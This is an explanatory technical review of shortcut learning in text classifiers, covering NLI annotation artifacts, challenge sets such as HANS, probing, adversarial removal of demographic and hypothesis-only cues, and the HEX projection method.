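# Removing known shortcuts from text encoders: adversarial and projection methods, and their limits on unseen shortcuts

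## Shortcuts in text encoders and the tests that expose them

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Classifiers built on encoders flag abusive comments, rate film reviews and judge whether one statement follows from another. They learn whatever predicts the labels in their training examples, including patterns that have nothing to do with the task. If most training examples containing the word "not" are labelled "contradiction", a model can score well by checking for "not". The word is a cue, a feature of the input. The rule "if 'not' appears, answer contradiction" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data without performing the intended task.

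From 2018 on, researchers developed methods for removing a shortcut when they knew its cue, or at least the kind of cue, in advance. Some methods train the encoder so that a second network cannot recover the cue from the vector. Others use projection. HEX, for example, subtracts from a model's output whatever can be linearly predicted from the output of a second model, which is limited to superficial features such as which words occur. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from one task, natural language inference, and from a few tests that researchers built after seeing how well models could perform using shortcuts alone.

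### From text to label

The classifier that Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, take as their starting point shows the parts clearly. Each word gets a vector. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, turns the word vectors into one vector per sentence, h₁ and h₂. The model then forms

m = [h₁; h₂; h₁ − h₂; h₁ ⊙ h₂],

where the semicolons join vectors end to end and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. A small network maps m to a label. That last network is the classifier head, and the vector it receives is the representation.

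BERT, the pretrained encoder in most of the experiments on this subject, processes both sentences as one sequence, so the vector for a word in one sentence can depend on words in the other. Large language models can also serve as the encoder. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses Llama-2-7B with a classification head that takes the vector of the last input token. In all of these designs, the encoder may record a cue that the head ignores, which is why Zhou and Bansal treat changing the word vectors and changing how the classifier uses them as separate remedies.

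### Natural language inference and its three cues

In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". One premise in the 2015 Stanford dataset SNLI is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether it is true.

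Crowdworkers for SNLI read a premise, such as an image caption, and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. MNLI, a 2018 dataset with 392,702 training pairs, repeated the procedure with text from many genres. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers settled into habits. They wrote entailed sentences by dropping words or replacing a specific term with a general one. They added a purpose or a cause to write neutral sentences, and often negated something to write contradictions. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. The sample entailment in the SNLI guidelines was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

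These habits produced three cues. One is negation. Gururangan and colleagues list "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong indicators of contradiction. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled 100 MNLI pairs that the best sentence encoder of the time had got wrong, and attributed 13 percent of the errors to negation words that led it to answer "contradiction".

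Another cue is word overlap. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2 percent of neutral and contradictory ones. Complete overlap is uncommon, but because the three classes are nearly equal in size, about 96 percent of the pairs that show it are entailments. Naik and colleagues attributed 29 percent of their sampled errors to overlap, mostly cases where a model wrongly predicted entailment for a pair with a high share of words in common.

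Finally, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier without the premises. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9 and 52.3 percent, against a baseline of about 35 percent. The classifier can draw on several cues in the hypothesis, including words associated with contradiction. It cannot use word overlap, which depends on the premise as well, so a method that targets the cues available to a hypothesis-only model does not directly address overlap.

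Full NLI models also benefit from these cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. DIIN, the strongest of the three models they tested, scored 87.6 percent on the first group in MNLI's matched test set and 64.1 percent on the second. The lower score is still far above chance, so the model had learned something besides the cues. They also noted that deleting the easy examples would create new cues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed pairs, making it a cue against contradiction.

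Newer datasets also have this problem. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports hypothesis-only accuracy between 40.7 and 57.8 percent on three Hebrew NLI datasets, where chance is 33.3 percent. Scores are lowest on a dataset whose contradictions come from rule-based edits and whose neutral hypotheses come from other documents. These methods reduce the cue but do not remove it.

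### Challenge sets: the stress tests and HANS

An ordinary test set contains the same patterns as the training set, so it cannot reveal a shortcut. A challenge set is test data built so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

For their NLI stress tests, Naik and colleagues took the MNLI development pairs and attached a phrase that is always true, which changes neither the sentence's logical content nor the correct label. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of words the two sentences have in common. The negation test adds "and false is not true". The model with the best MNLI score in the study fell from 74.2 percent to 47.2 on the overlap test and 39.5 on the negation test. The odd phrasing rarely confused people, whose labels matched the intended ones 91 percent of the time on the overlap test.

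A poor score on the negation test is weak evidence that a model relies on negation words. If the added "not" triggered the contradiction shortcut, the new errors should be false contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in those. The models instead answered "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words lowered the proportion of overlapping words.

Training on the tests can raise a model's score without teaching it to ignore similar distractions. When Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent model on data that included the negation phrase, its score on that test rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent. The retrained model scored 49.0 percent when the test used a different phrase, "green is not red". *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) found that training on a small number of overlap or negation examples can erase the performance gap on the corresponding test. Given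 the retraining result, a model that recovers in this way may have learned little more than to disregard one phrase.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which tests for the overlap shortcut with pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only some of them. The pairs target three heuristics, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The counts show how many MNLI training pairs support each heuristic and how many contradict it, and the last column gives the accuracy of MNLI-trained BERT on pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

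| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
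| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

Only 261 pairs in MNLI contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can fit those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on lexical overlap.

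For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. If a model trained on MNLI predicts "neutral" or "contradiction", either counts as non-entailment.

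Chance is therefore 50 percent. A model that follows the heuristics perfectly always answers "entailment" and gets half the pairs right. A model that picks at random among the three MNLI labels also averages 50 percent, getting a third of the entailments and two thirds of the non-entailments right. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, report the average over the two labels for this reason. BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI and between 95 and 99 percent on the HANS entailments, but it failed on nearly all the non-entailments. Its overall HANS score of about 55 percent hides this failure, so the non-entailment score is more informative.

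Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent accuracy on a subset of HANS and, unlike the models, were almost equally accurate on both labels. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

HANS scores are also noisy, so a gain of a few points from a single run is little evidence of improvement. Bhargava and colleagues found that published scores for base-sized BERT with ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 50.0 to 62.5 percent. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, the same kind of model averaged 9.5 percent on the lexical-overlap non-entailments, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points across three runs.

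BERT could handle the HANS sentences when its training data included similar ones. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, about 8 percent of its size, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on every part of HANS. Results were mixed when they withheld some sentence types from training. BERT scored 0 percent on entailments with a passive premise when the training set contained only non-entailed passives, presumably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

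### Containing a cue, using it, and doing the task without it

Studies of shortcut removal measure three things that are easy to confuse. The most directly measurable is whether the encoder's representation contains the shortcut cue. Researchers test this by freezing the encoder and training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the cue from the encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the cue.

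A cue's presence in a representation does not show that the model's prediction depends on it. Earlier work had found that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet BERT scored 0 percent on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information but had not learned from MNLI how it bears on inference. A model can likewise encode a cue without using it. A good representation should encode "not", because the meaning of a sentence depends on it, and the fault is in treating the word as enough to decide the answer.

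Changing a cue while holding the rest of the input fixed shows whether a model's prediction depends on that cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering about 0.3 percent of the training set, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify sentiment. On positive test reviews, accuracy was 84 percent with the original names and 54 percent with the "negative" actor's name substituted. They also intervened on the model's activations, which supports a causal claim that a probe cannot. Copying only the activations along the suspected pathway from a run with the "negative" name into a run with a random name reproduced 57 percent of the drop on positive reviews.

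Whether the model can do the task without the cue is a separate question. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted the word "honestly" in short texts so that it appeared least often in those labelled "neutral" and increasingly often in those labelled "amusement", "joy" and "excitement". BERT classified 91.4 percent of the test texts correctly while the pattern held. When they reversed the pattern, accuracy fell to 20.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four emotions.

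A model could stop using a shortcut such as the word "honestly" and still classify badly. A higher score on a challenge set can also come from a new bias, so a claim that a model has learned the task needs accuracy figures from both the challenge set and a standard test set. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its accuracy rose from 82 to 87 percent on the HANS challenge set but fell from 91 to 75 percent on MNLI, a standard benchmark. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment", which raises accuracy on HANS but lowers it elsewhere.

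### How recent language models do on the old tests

Prompted language models now do well on MNLI itself. Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 91 percent without any worked examples in the prompt, while their fine-tuned BERT scored 84. Much of the remaining error may be disagreement over labels. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked 40 MNLI pairs on which Llama 3.1 405B's answer differed from the official label, and found some ambiguity in every one.

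GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS, compared with 52 percent for the fine-tuned BERT. Its score is above the crowdworkers' average and below the linguists'. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current frontier models would probably score at least as high. None of these studies ran the 2018 stress tests. A small recent model can still do poorly on new NLI data. On the new Hebrew dataset, gpt-5.4-mini agreed with 73.7 percent of the labels overall but only 45.7 percent of the contradiction labels, though errors in the automatically generated labels may explain some of that gap.

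Models fine-tuned on MNLI do much worse. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of the dataset. Both reached 92 to 93 percent on MNLI. On the HANS non-entailments they scored 39.2 and 45.1 percent, better than BERT in 2019 but still below chance. GPT-4o had no such training, which suggests that models learn much of the shortcut from MNLI itself, although GPT-4o is a very different model from these two. Gao and colleagues also tried a training objective that penalises the model for fitting the answers when given a written description of the misleading rule, and rewards it for fitting them when given a description of the right one. The two HANS scores rose to 47.5 and 50.3 percent.

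## Training an encoder against an adversary: author demographics and hypothesis-only bias

Adversarial removal modifies the encoder while it learns the task. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the cue from the encoder's vector, and each training step also updates the encoder to make those predictions worse. If the vector contains no information about the cue, the classifier head cannot use a shortcut based on it.

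Researchers used adversarial training in 2018 to try to remove information about tweet authors' race, gender and age from an encoder's vectors, and in 2019 to try to remove the bias that lets a model guess a natural language inference (NLI) label from the hypothesis alone. In both cases, the adversary performed poorly by the end of training, but a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's vectors recovered much of the information the adversary had missed.

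### The adversarial loss and the gradient reversal layer

The encoder h turns a text x into a vector h(x). The task head c predicts the task label y from that vector, and the adversary a predicts the cue z from the same vector. The encoder and the head minimise

L_task(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L_adv(a(h(x)), z),

while the adversary minimises L_adv, its own prediction error. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts against success on the task. At λ = 0 the encoder trains as usual. A large λ removes more of the cue but can also strip out information that the task needs.

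Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to pursue both goals in a single training run. They wanted image classifiers to work on a new kind of image, so their adversary predicted which of two image collections a picture came from. Between the encoder and the adversary they placed a gradient reversal layer. A training step then runs as follows:

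1. The encoder computes the vector. The head receives it directly, and the adversary receives it through the reversal layer, which leaves it unchanged.
2. The head and the adversary each adjust their own weights to reduce their own error.
3. Both send a gradient back to the encoder, showing how its weights affect their error. The reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ.
4. The encoder updates its weights θ by θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ), where μ is the learning rate. This lowers the task error and raises the adversary's.

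The goal of training is a saddle point, where the adversary cannot reduce its error by changing its weights, and the encoder and head cannot reduce the combined loss by changing theirs. If removal is complete, the vectors have the same distribution for every value of the cue, and even the best adversary can predict the cue no better than chance. Ganin and Lempitsky use the adversary's error to estimate how far apart the distributions are, but the estimate holds only if the adversary is the best one available for the current encoder, which the training procedure does not check.

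### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used about 166,000 training tweets with race labels, which an earlier project had inferred from location and wording, and 160,000 with hand-annotated gender and age. One main task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, using emojis they had removed from the text as labels. The other was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that race, gender and age did not predict the task label and random guessing would be right half the time.

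After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The adversary's accuracy had been within four percentage points of 50 percent in every case.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy without adversarial training | Probe accuracy after it | Task accuracy without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
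| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

The method removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but less than a fifth of the information about gender. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe for the sentiment encoder recovered race with 59.7 percent accuracy, so the figures in the table may understate the leak.

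In balanced data, an author's race is not a shortcut because it does not help predict sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also built skewed training sets in which race does help, because each group of authors is concentrated in one sentiment class. Without an adversary, a probe recovered race from the sentiment encoder 73.5 percent of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 60.6 percent, while sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5 to 76.8 percent.

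Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries with different starting weights reduced the probe's accuracy at recovering race to 54.8 percent on the balanced sentiment data and 58.6 percent on the skewed data. Enlarging a single adversary's hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy on the skewed data to between 63.8 and 69.4 percent. Settings that worked for gender often failed for age. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50 percent accuracy, and with ten adversaries the model did not learn the main task.

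### Why an adversary at chance does not prove removal

The encoder might have learned to hide the attribute only in its training tweets, and this overfitting could explain the gap between adversary and probe. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training and testing probes on the training tweets alone. The probes still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent, so the encoder had not removed the attribute even from those tweets.

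A likelier explanation is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Each encoder update moves the vectors in whatever direction makes the current adversary less accurate. The adversary may then score 50 percent because its weights are out of date, even though the information is still in the vectors. A probe trains on fixed vectors, so it can learn to use the information that remains.

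Adversary accuracy is even less informative when the cue is correlated with the task label, as it is in any dataset with a shortcut. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give an example in which a representation consists of two numbers, one for a person's profession and one for gender. The encoder must combine them into a single number from which the head predicts profession. It could keep only the profession number or mix in a little of the gender number. Both choices leave the adversary at 50 percent accuracy and the head at 100 percent, but the mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training moves the encoder toward it. They prove a general version of this for linear models on a frozen representation.

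They then tested adversarial removal on MNLI, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, as the encoder and Gururangan and colleagues' four negation words as the cue. They measured each model's reliance on negation by taking the pairs where the cue points to the wrong answer and comparing its accuracy on them with that of a model trained on data without the correlation. Adversarial training reduced the reliance but left a substantial part of it. It made no significant difference on two sets of tweets, where the cues were gender and race. It also made an MNLI model that had not relied on negation begin to rely on it.

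The adversary's accuracy could not have shown any of this. If 80 percent of contradictions contain a negation word and 80 percent of the other pairs do not, an adversary can still predict negation with 80 percent accuracy from a vector that encodes only the correct NLI label. Complete and partial removal can therefore give the same adversary accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues also object to Elazar and Goldberg's test because a probe can find an attribute that the model does not use. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in which African American English went mostly with one sentiment and Standard American English with the other. Their results support the objection, since adversarial training made the model rely less on dialect even though its representation still contained it. A linear probe's accuracy at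 recovering the dialect from the last hidden layer fell only from 85.6 to 84.3 percent. But the gap between the two dialects in true positive rate, the share of positive cases that the model identifies, shrank from 31.8 to 13.0 points, and overall accuracy rose from 71.6 to 74.3 percent.

### A hypothesis-only adversary for inference

The demographic experiments need a label for the attribute, but hypothesis-only bias has no such label because it combines many cues, such as negation words and sentence length. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, therefore trained the adversary to predict the NLI label from the hypothesis vector and treated whatever made that prediction possible as bias.

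They derive the method from a different goal: predicting the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y, which a model cannot do while ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H).

They treat the last term as constant, assuming that premises and hypotheses are independent when the label is unknown. SNLI does not fit this assumption well, since its workers wrote each hypothesis after reading the premise. Dropping the constant leaves the usual NLI objective minus a term for how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. The adversary estimates that term, and the gradient reversal layer subtracts it when updating the hypothesis encoder.

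A variant uses no separate adversary. It replaces the premise in some training pairs with a random one and reverses the hypothesis encoder's gradient for those pairs, which penalises the model for predicting the original label when the premise is irrelevant.

Belinkov and colleagues tested both methods on a toy problem. They made pairs of letter strings in which the premise entails the hypothesis if their first letters match, then added the letter "c" to every entailed hypothesis in the training set. An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and failed on test data that lacked it. With high enough weights on the adversarial term, both methods reached 100 percent on the test data, although the random-premise method failed when too many premises were random.

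The results on real data were less clear. The same group used InferSent, a recurrent sentence encoder that scores 84.22 percent on SNLI. In Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, the adversary lowered this score to 83.56 percent and random premises lowered it to 78.30 percent. Some loss is expected, because the biases also hold in SNLI's own test set and a model that ignores them loses the correct guesses they allow.

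The evidence for the method comes from testing SNLI-trained models on other datasets, whose biases are different or absent. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the twelve test sets in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Hypothesis-only adversary | Random premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 68.02% | −1.75 | −12.42 |
| SciTail | 58.14% | −0.47 | −7.06 |
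| ADD-ONE-RTE | 66.15% | 0.00 | +17.31 |
| JOCI | 41.50% | +0.24 | −1.87 |
| MPE | 57.65% | +0.45 | −5.30 |
| DPR | 49.86% | +1.10 | −0.45 |
| MNLI matched | 45.86% | +1.38 | −2.10 |
| FN+ | 50.87% | +1.61 | +6.16 |
| MNLI mismatched | 47.57% | +1.67 | −3.91 |
| SICK | 25.64% | +1.80 | +31.11 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50% | +1.99 | +4.71 |
| SPR | 52.48% | +6.51 | +12.94 |

The adversary helped on nine of the twelve test sets, with a median change of just over one point. Its one large gain was on SPR, a dataset built from semantic-role annotations, where the cues learned from SNLI are especially misleading. Random premises produced much larger gains on five test sets and losses on seven. These figures are favourable because Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings for nearly every test set using labelled development data from the same dataset, which someone facing an unfamiliar dataset would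 not have.

Some of the large gains probably do not come from better inference. The random-premise model that gained 17 points on ADD-ONE-RTE lost nearly 50 on SNLI, which left it at about 34.6 percent, roughly the score for always guessing SNLI's most common label.

The result on SNLI-hard also counts against the method. This test set contains the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, so removing the bias should improve accuracy on it. Instead, accuracy fell by 1.75 points with the adversary, and by 4.21 points when Belinkov and colleagues raised the adversarial weights. The higher weights also increased the gain on SICK to almost 11 points, but turned a small gain on JOCI into a loss of 2.2. Accuracy on SNLI-hard may have fallen because the test set has biases of its own, or because the encoder lost information about the hypothesis that the task requires.

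The hypothesis encoder still contained the bias after adversarial training. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on it, the classifier did almost as well as one that had trained its own encoder. Even on an encoder with random weights, a classifier reached 63.26 percent accuracy, compared with 34.28 percent for always choosing the most common label. They suspected that the bias came from the word vectors, which stayed fixed throughout training. Elazar and Goldberg had traced most of the leak in their own model to the recurrent network instead, by combining word vectors from one encoder with the recurrent network from another. With random premises and high adversarial weights, the new classifier did worse than on the random encoder, but the NLI model's own accuracy also dropped.

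The adversary had a small and inconsistent effect on how the model used individual cue words. Compared with ordinary training, it made the model 14 percent less likely to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained "nobody" and 19 percent more likely when it contained "asleep", and it made no difference for "no". None of these experiments measured reliance on word overlap, which the adversary does not target.

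### More adversaries

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, asked whether several adversaries could remove what one had left behind. They trained up to 20 at once on the same hypothesis vector and averaged their losses, so the encoder and head minimise

(1 − λ) · L_task − (λ/n) · Σ L_adv,i,

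where n is the number of adversaries. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, and reported the best score among them.

| Adversaries during training | Vector length 256 | Length 512 | Length 1,024 | Length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
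| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Using more adversaries reduced how much bias a linear classifier could recover, and longer vectors needed more adversaries. Over ten runs per setting, the difference between one adversary and five was statistically significant at every vector length except 256, where one did nearly as well as five. Belinkov and colleagues had used a single adversary with long vectors, which helps explain why they found so much bias left. In every setting, the classifier still scored well above the 34 percent expected from guessing.

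The improvement also depended on the kind of classifier used to measure it. When the encoder was trained against ten linear adversaries, a new linear classifier reached 56 percent accuracy on its 2,048-dimensional vectors. A classifier with hidden layers reached 66 percent, which is what a linear classifier reaches when the encoder has had no adversarial training. Adversaries with hidden layers lowered the hidden-layer classifier's accuracy to 62 percent but raised the linear classifier's to 61. The NLI model's own head has a hidden layer, so the model may still use the bias even when linear classifiers score low.

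Transfer also improved, with an average gain over ordinary training of 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 points with twenty across 13 test sets, including SNLI itself. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two datasets, SPR (+13.5) and FN+ (+12.2). The mean gain on the other eleven is 0.6 points, and accuracy fell slightly on three of them. In a separate comparison over several runs, twenty adversaries raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by a statistically significant 1.6 points, where Belinkov and colleagues had found a loss.

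Even the two large gains are doubtful. Stacey and colleagues used the same architecture as Belinkov and colleagues, but their ordinary model scored much lower on SPR (30.35 percent, compared with 52.48) and FN+ (38.43 percent, compared with 50.87). After gains of 12 to 14 points, their best models were still slightly below the earlier ordinary model on FN+ and well below it on SPR. On SICK, their ordinary model scored 25 points higher than the earlier one. Accuracy on these datasets evidently varies a great deal with training details unrelated to adversaries, so changes of one or two points are weak evidence for the method.

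### Instability, and what replaced the adversary

Researchers complained early on that adversarial training was hard to control. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), which applied it to word embeddings, calls it "hard to get right and often touchy" because training quickly diverges under the wrong settings.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the reversal layer. In ordinary training, every weight changes to reduce the same loss. With the reversal layer, the encoder, head and adversary are in effect three players in a game, each with a different loss, and their combined movement can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Complex numbers a + ib describe this movement near an equilibrium, where a negative a means a pull inward and b is the speed of rotation. When rotation is stronger than the pull, gradient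 descent settles only if the learning rate is below −2a/(b² − a²). With a = −1, increasing b from 10 to 100 lowers this limit from about 0.02 to 0.0002, so a learning rate that works in one setting can fail in another.

To address this, Acuna and colleagues compute the gradient twice per step and average the two, which follows the curved path more accurately. This raised accuracy from 71.7 to 73.8 percent on a benchmark for transfer from synthetic to real images, and they report gains on product reviews too. They measured accuracy on the new domain, so it remains unclear whether more stable training would also reduce what a probe can recover.

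Han and colleagues kept the usual optimiser but used several adversaries, with a penalty that makes each rely on different features of the vector. Across ten runs, the gap in true positive rate fell from 13.0 points with one adversary to 8.4 with several, and its standard deviation fell from 3.8 to 1.8. A linear probe still recovered the dialect 84.5 percent of the time.

Papers from 2026 mostly repeat the 2018 findings. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that adversarial training can be unstable, is sensitive to the adversary's capacity, and often removes attributes incompletely. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that new classifiers again recovered attributes after adversarial training. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti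 (2026) found that a non-linear classifier could partly recover protected attributes even from language models fine-tuned against an adversary.

Some researchers train the encoder without an adversary. Akbari and colleagues train it to reduce a statistical measure of dependence between the vectors and the attribute, calculated directly from the data. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use the same measure and add a second network that must reconstruct the original vector from the edited vector and the attribute, so that the encoder keeps all other information. They prove that removal is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero, though real training does not guarantee either. Other methods compute a linear edit in closed form, without iterative training.

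Gradient reversal is still used. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to a model that scores job applicants and treats λ as a setting to tune. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses it with RoBERTa and compares five weights between 0 and 1 to measure how much each lowers accuracy.

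## HEX: projecting out what a limited model can predict

HEX replaces the adversary with a linear regression. An adversary trained alongside the encoder can be out of date at any step, but a regression has an exact solution, which the training program recomputes for every batch. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* for image classifiers that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. Most of the methods they compared it with need every training image labelled by kind, whereas HEX needs only a prior judgement about which features are superficial. Wang and colleagues chose texture.

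HEX pairs the main model with a bias-only model, a network that can capture texture but very little about shape. During training, HEX removes from the two models' joint output whatever a linear regression can predict from the bias-only model's output. To lower its loss, the main model then has to find other evidence for the label.

### A network that registers only texture

The bias-only model builds on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a texture measure from the 1970s. Entry G_kl counts the pixels of grey level k whose neighbour in a chosen direction, such as to the right, has level l. A row of pixels with levels 0, 0, 1, 1 adds one count each to G₀₀, G₀₁ and G₁₁. The matrix reflects how smooth, rough, light or dark an image is, but not where anything is, so two images of different objects can have the same matrix. Wang and colleagues reduced the usual 256 grey levels to 16, which gives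 a 16-by-16 matrix.

They chose this measure after comparing it with two other classical ones. On a mixture of four collections of digit images, a classifier using co-occurrence counts identified the collection 95.2 percent of the time and the digit 16.4 percent of the time. With SURF features, which describe distinctive points in an image, the figures were 80.9 and 56.3 percent. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time for the collection and 10 percent for the digit.

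Exact counts have no useful gradient, so Wang and colleagues built a trainable version. It replaces each count with a soft threshold, min(max(a − φ, 0), 1), where a is a pixel value and φ a learned parameter. It does the same for the differences between neighbouring pixels and multiplies the two results to get a matrix like the original. A small network turns this matrix into a vector. Certain values of φ reproduce the original counts up to order and scale, but φ varies freely in training.

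Even after the texture network was trained to recognise digits, a separate classifier could recover the digit from its features only 14 to 16 percent of the time, depending on the learning rate, compared with 45 to 53 percent for the features of an ordinary one-layer network. A classifier could identify the source collection from either set of features about 70 percent of the time. Digit accuracy with the texture network's features was still a little above chance, so they carry some information about the task, which HEX also removes.

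### From three outputs to one residual

Let h(X) be the encoder's vectors for a batch of n images and g(X) the texture network's vectors. The final layer f takes both, joined end to end, and produces a score for each of c classes. HEX defines three outputs, each a matrix with n rows and c columns:

F_A = f([h(X), g(X)])

F_G = f([0, g(X)])

F_P = f([h(X), 0])

F_A uses all the evidence. F_G uses only texture, with zeros in place of the encoder's vectors, and F_P uses only the encoder.

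Subtracting F_G from F_A would not be enough, because the difference can still be correlated with F_G. HEX instead treats each column of F_A as the target of a linear regression on the columns of F_G. For class k it finds the coefficients β that minimise

‖F_A⁽ᵏ⁾ − F_G β‖².

The solution is β = (F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_GᵀF_A⁽ᵏ⁾, and the residual F_A⁽ᵏ⁾ − F_Gβ is the part of the class-k scores that texture cannot linearly explain. Repeating this for every class gives

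F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A.

The matrix in front of F_A is a projection. It deletes from each column anything that is a weighted sum of the columns of F_G, so every column of F_L is orthogonal to every column of F_G. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The encoder and the texture network process the batch, and the program normalises their outputs to the same scale.
2. The final layer computes F_A and F_G.
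3. The program computes F_L and measures the classification loss on it.
4. The gradient of this loss updates the encoder, the texture network and the final layer together.

At test time the model predicts with F_P, so it no longer needs the texture network.

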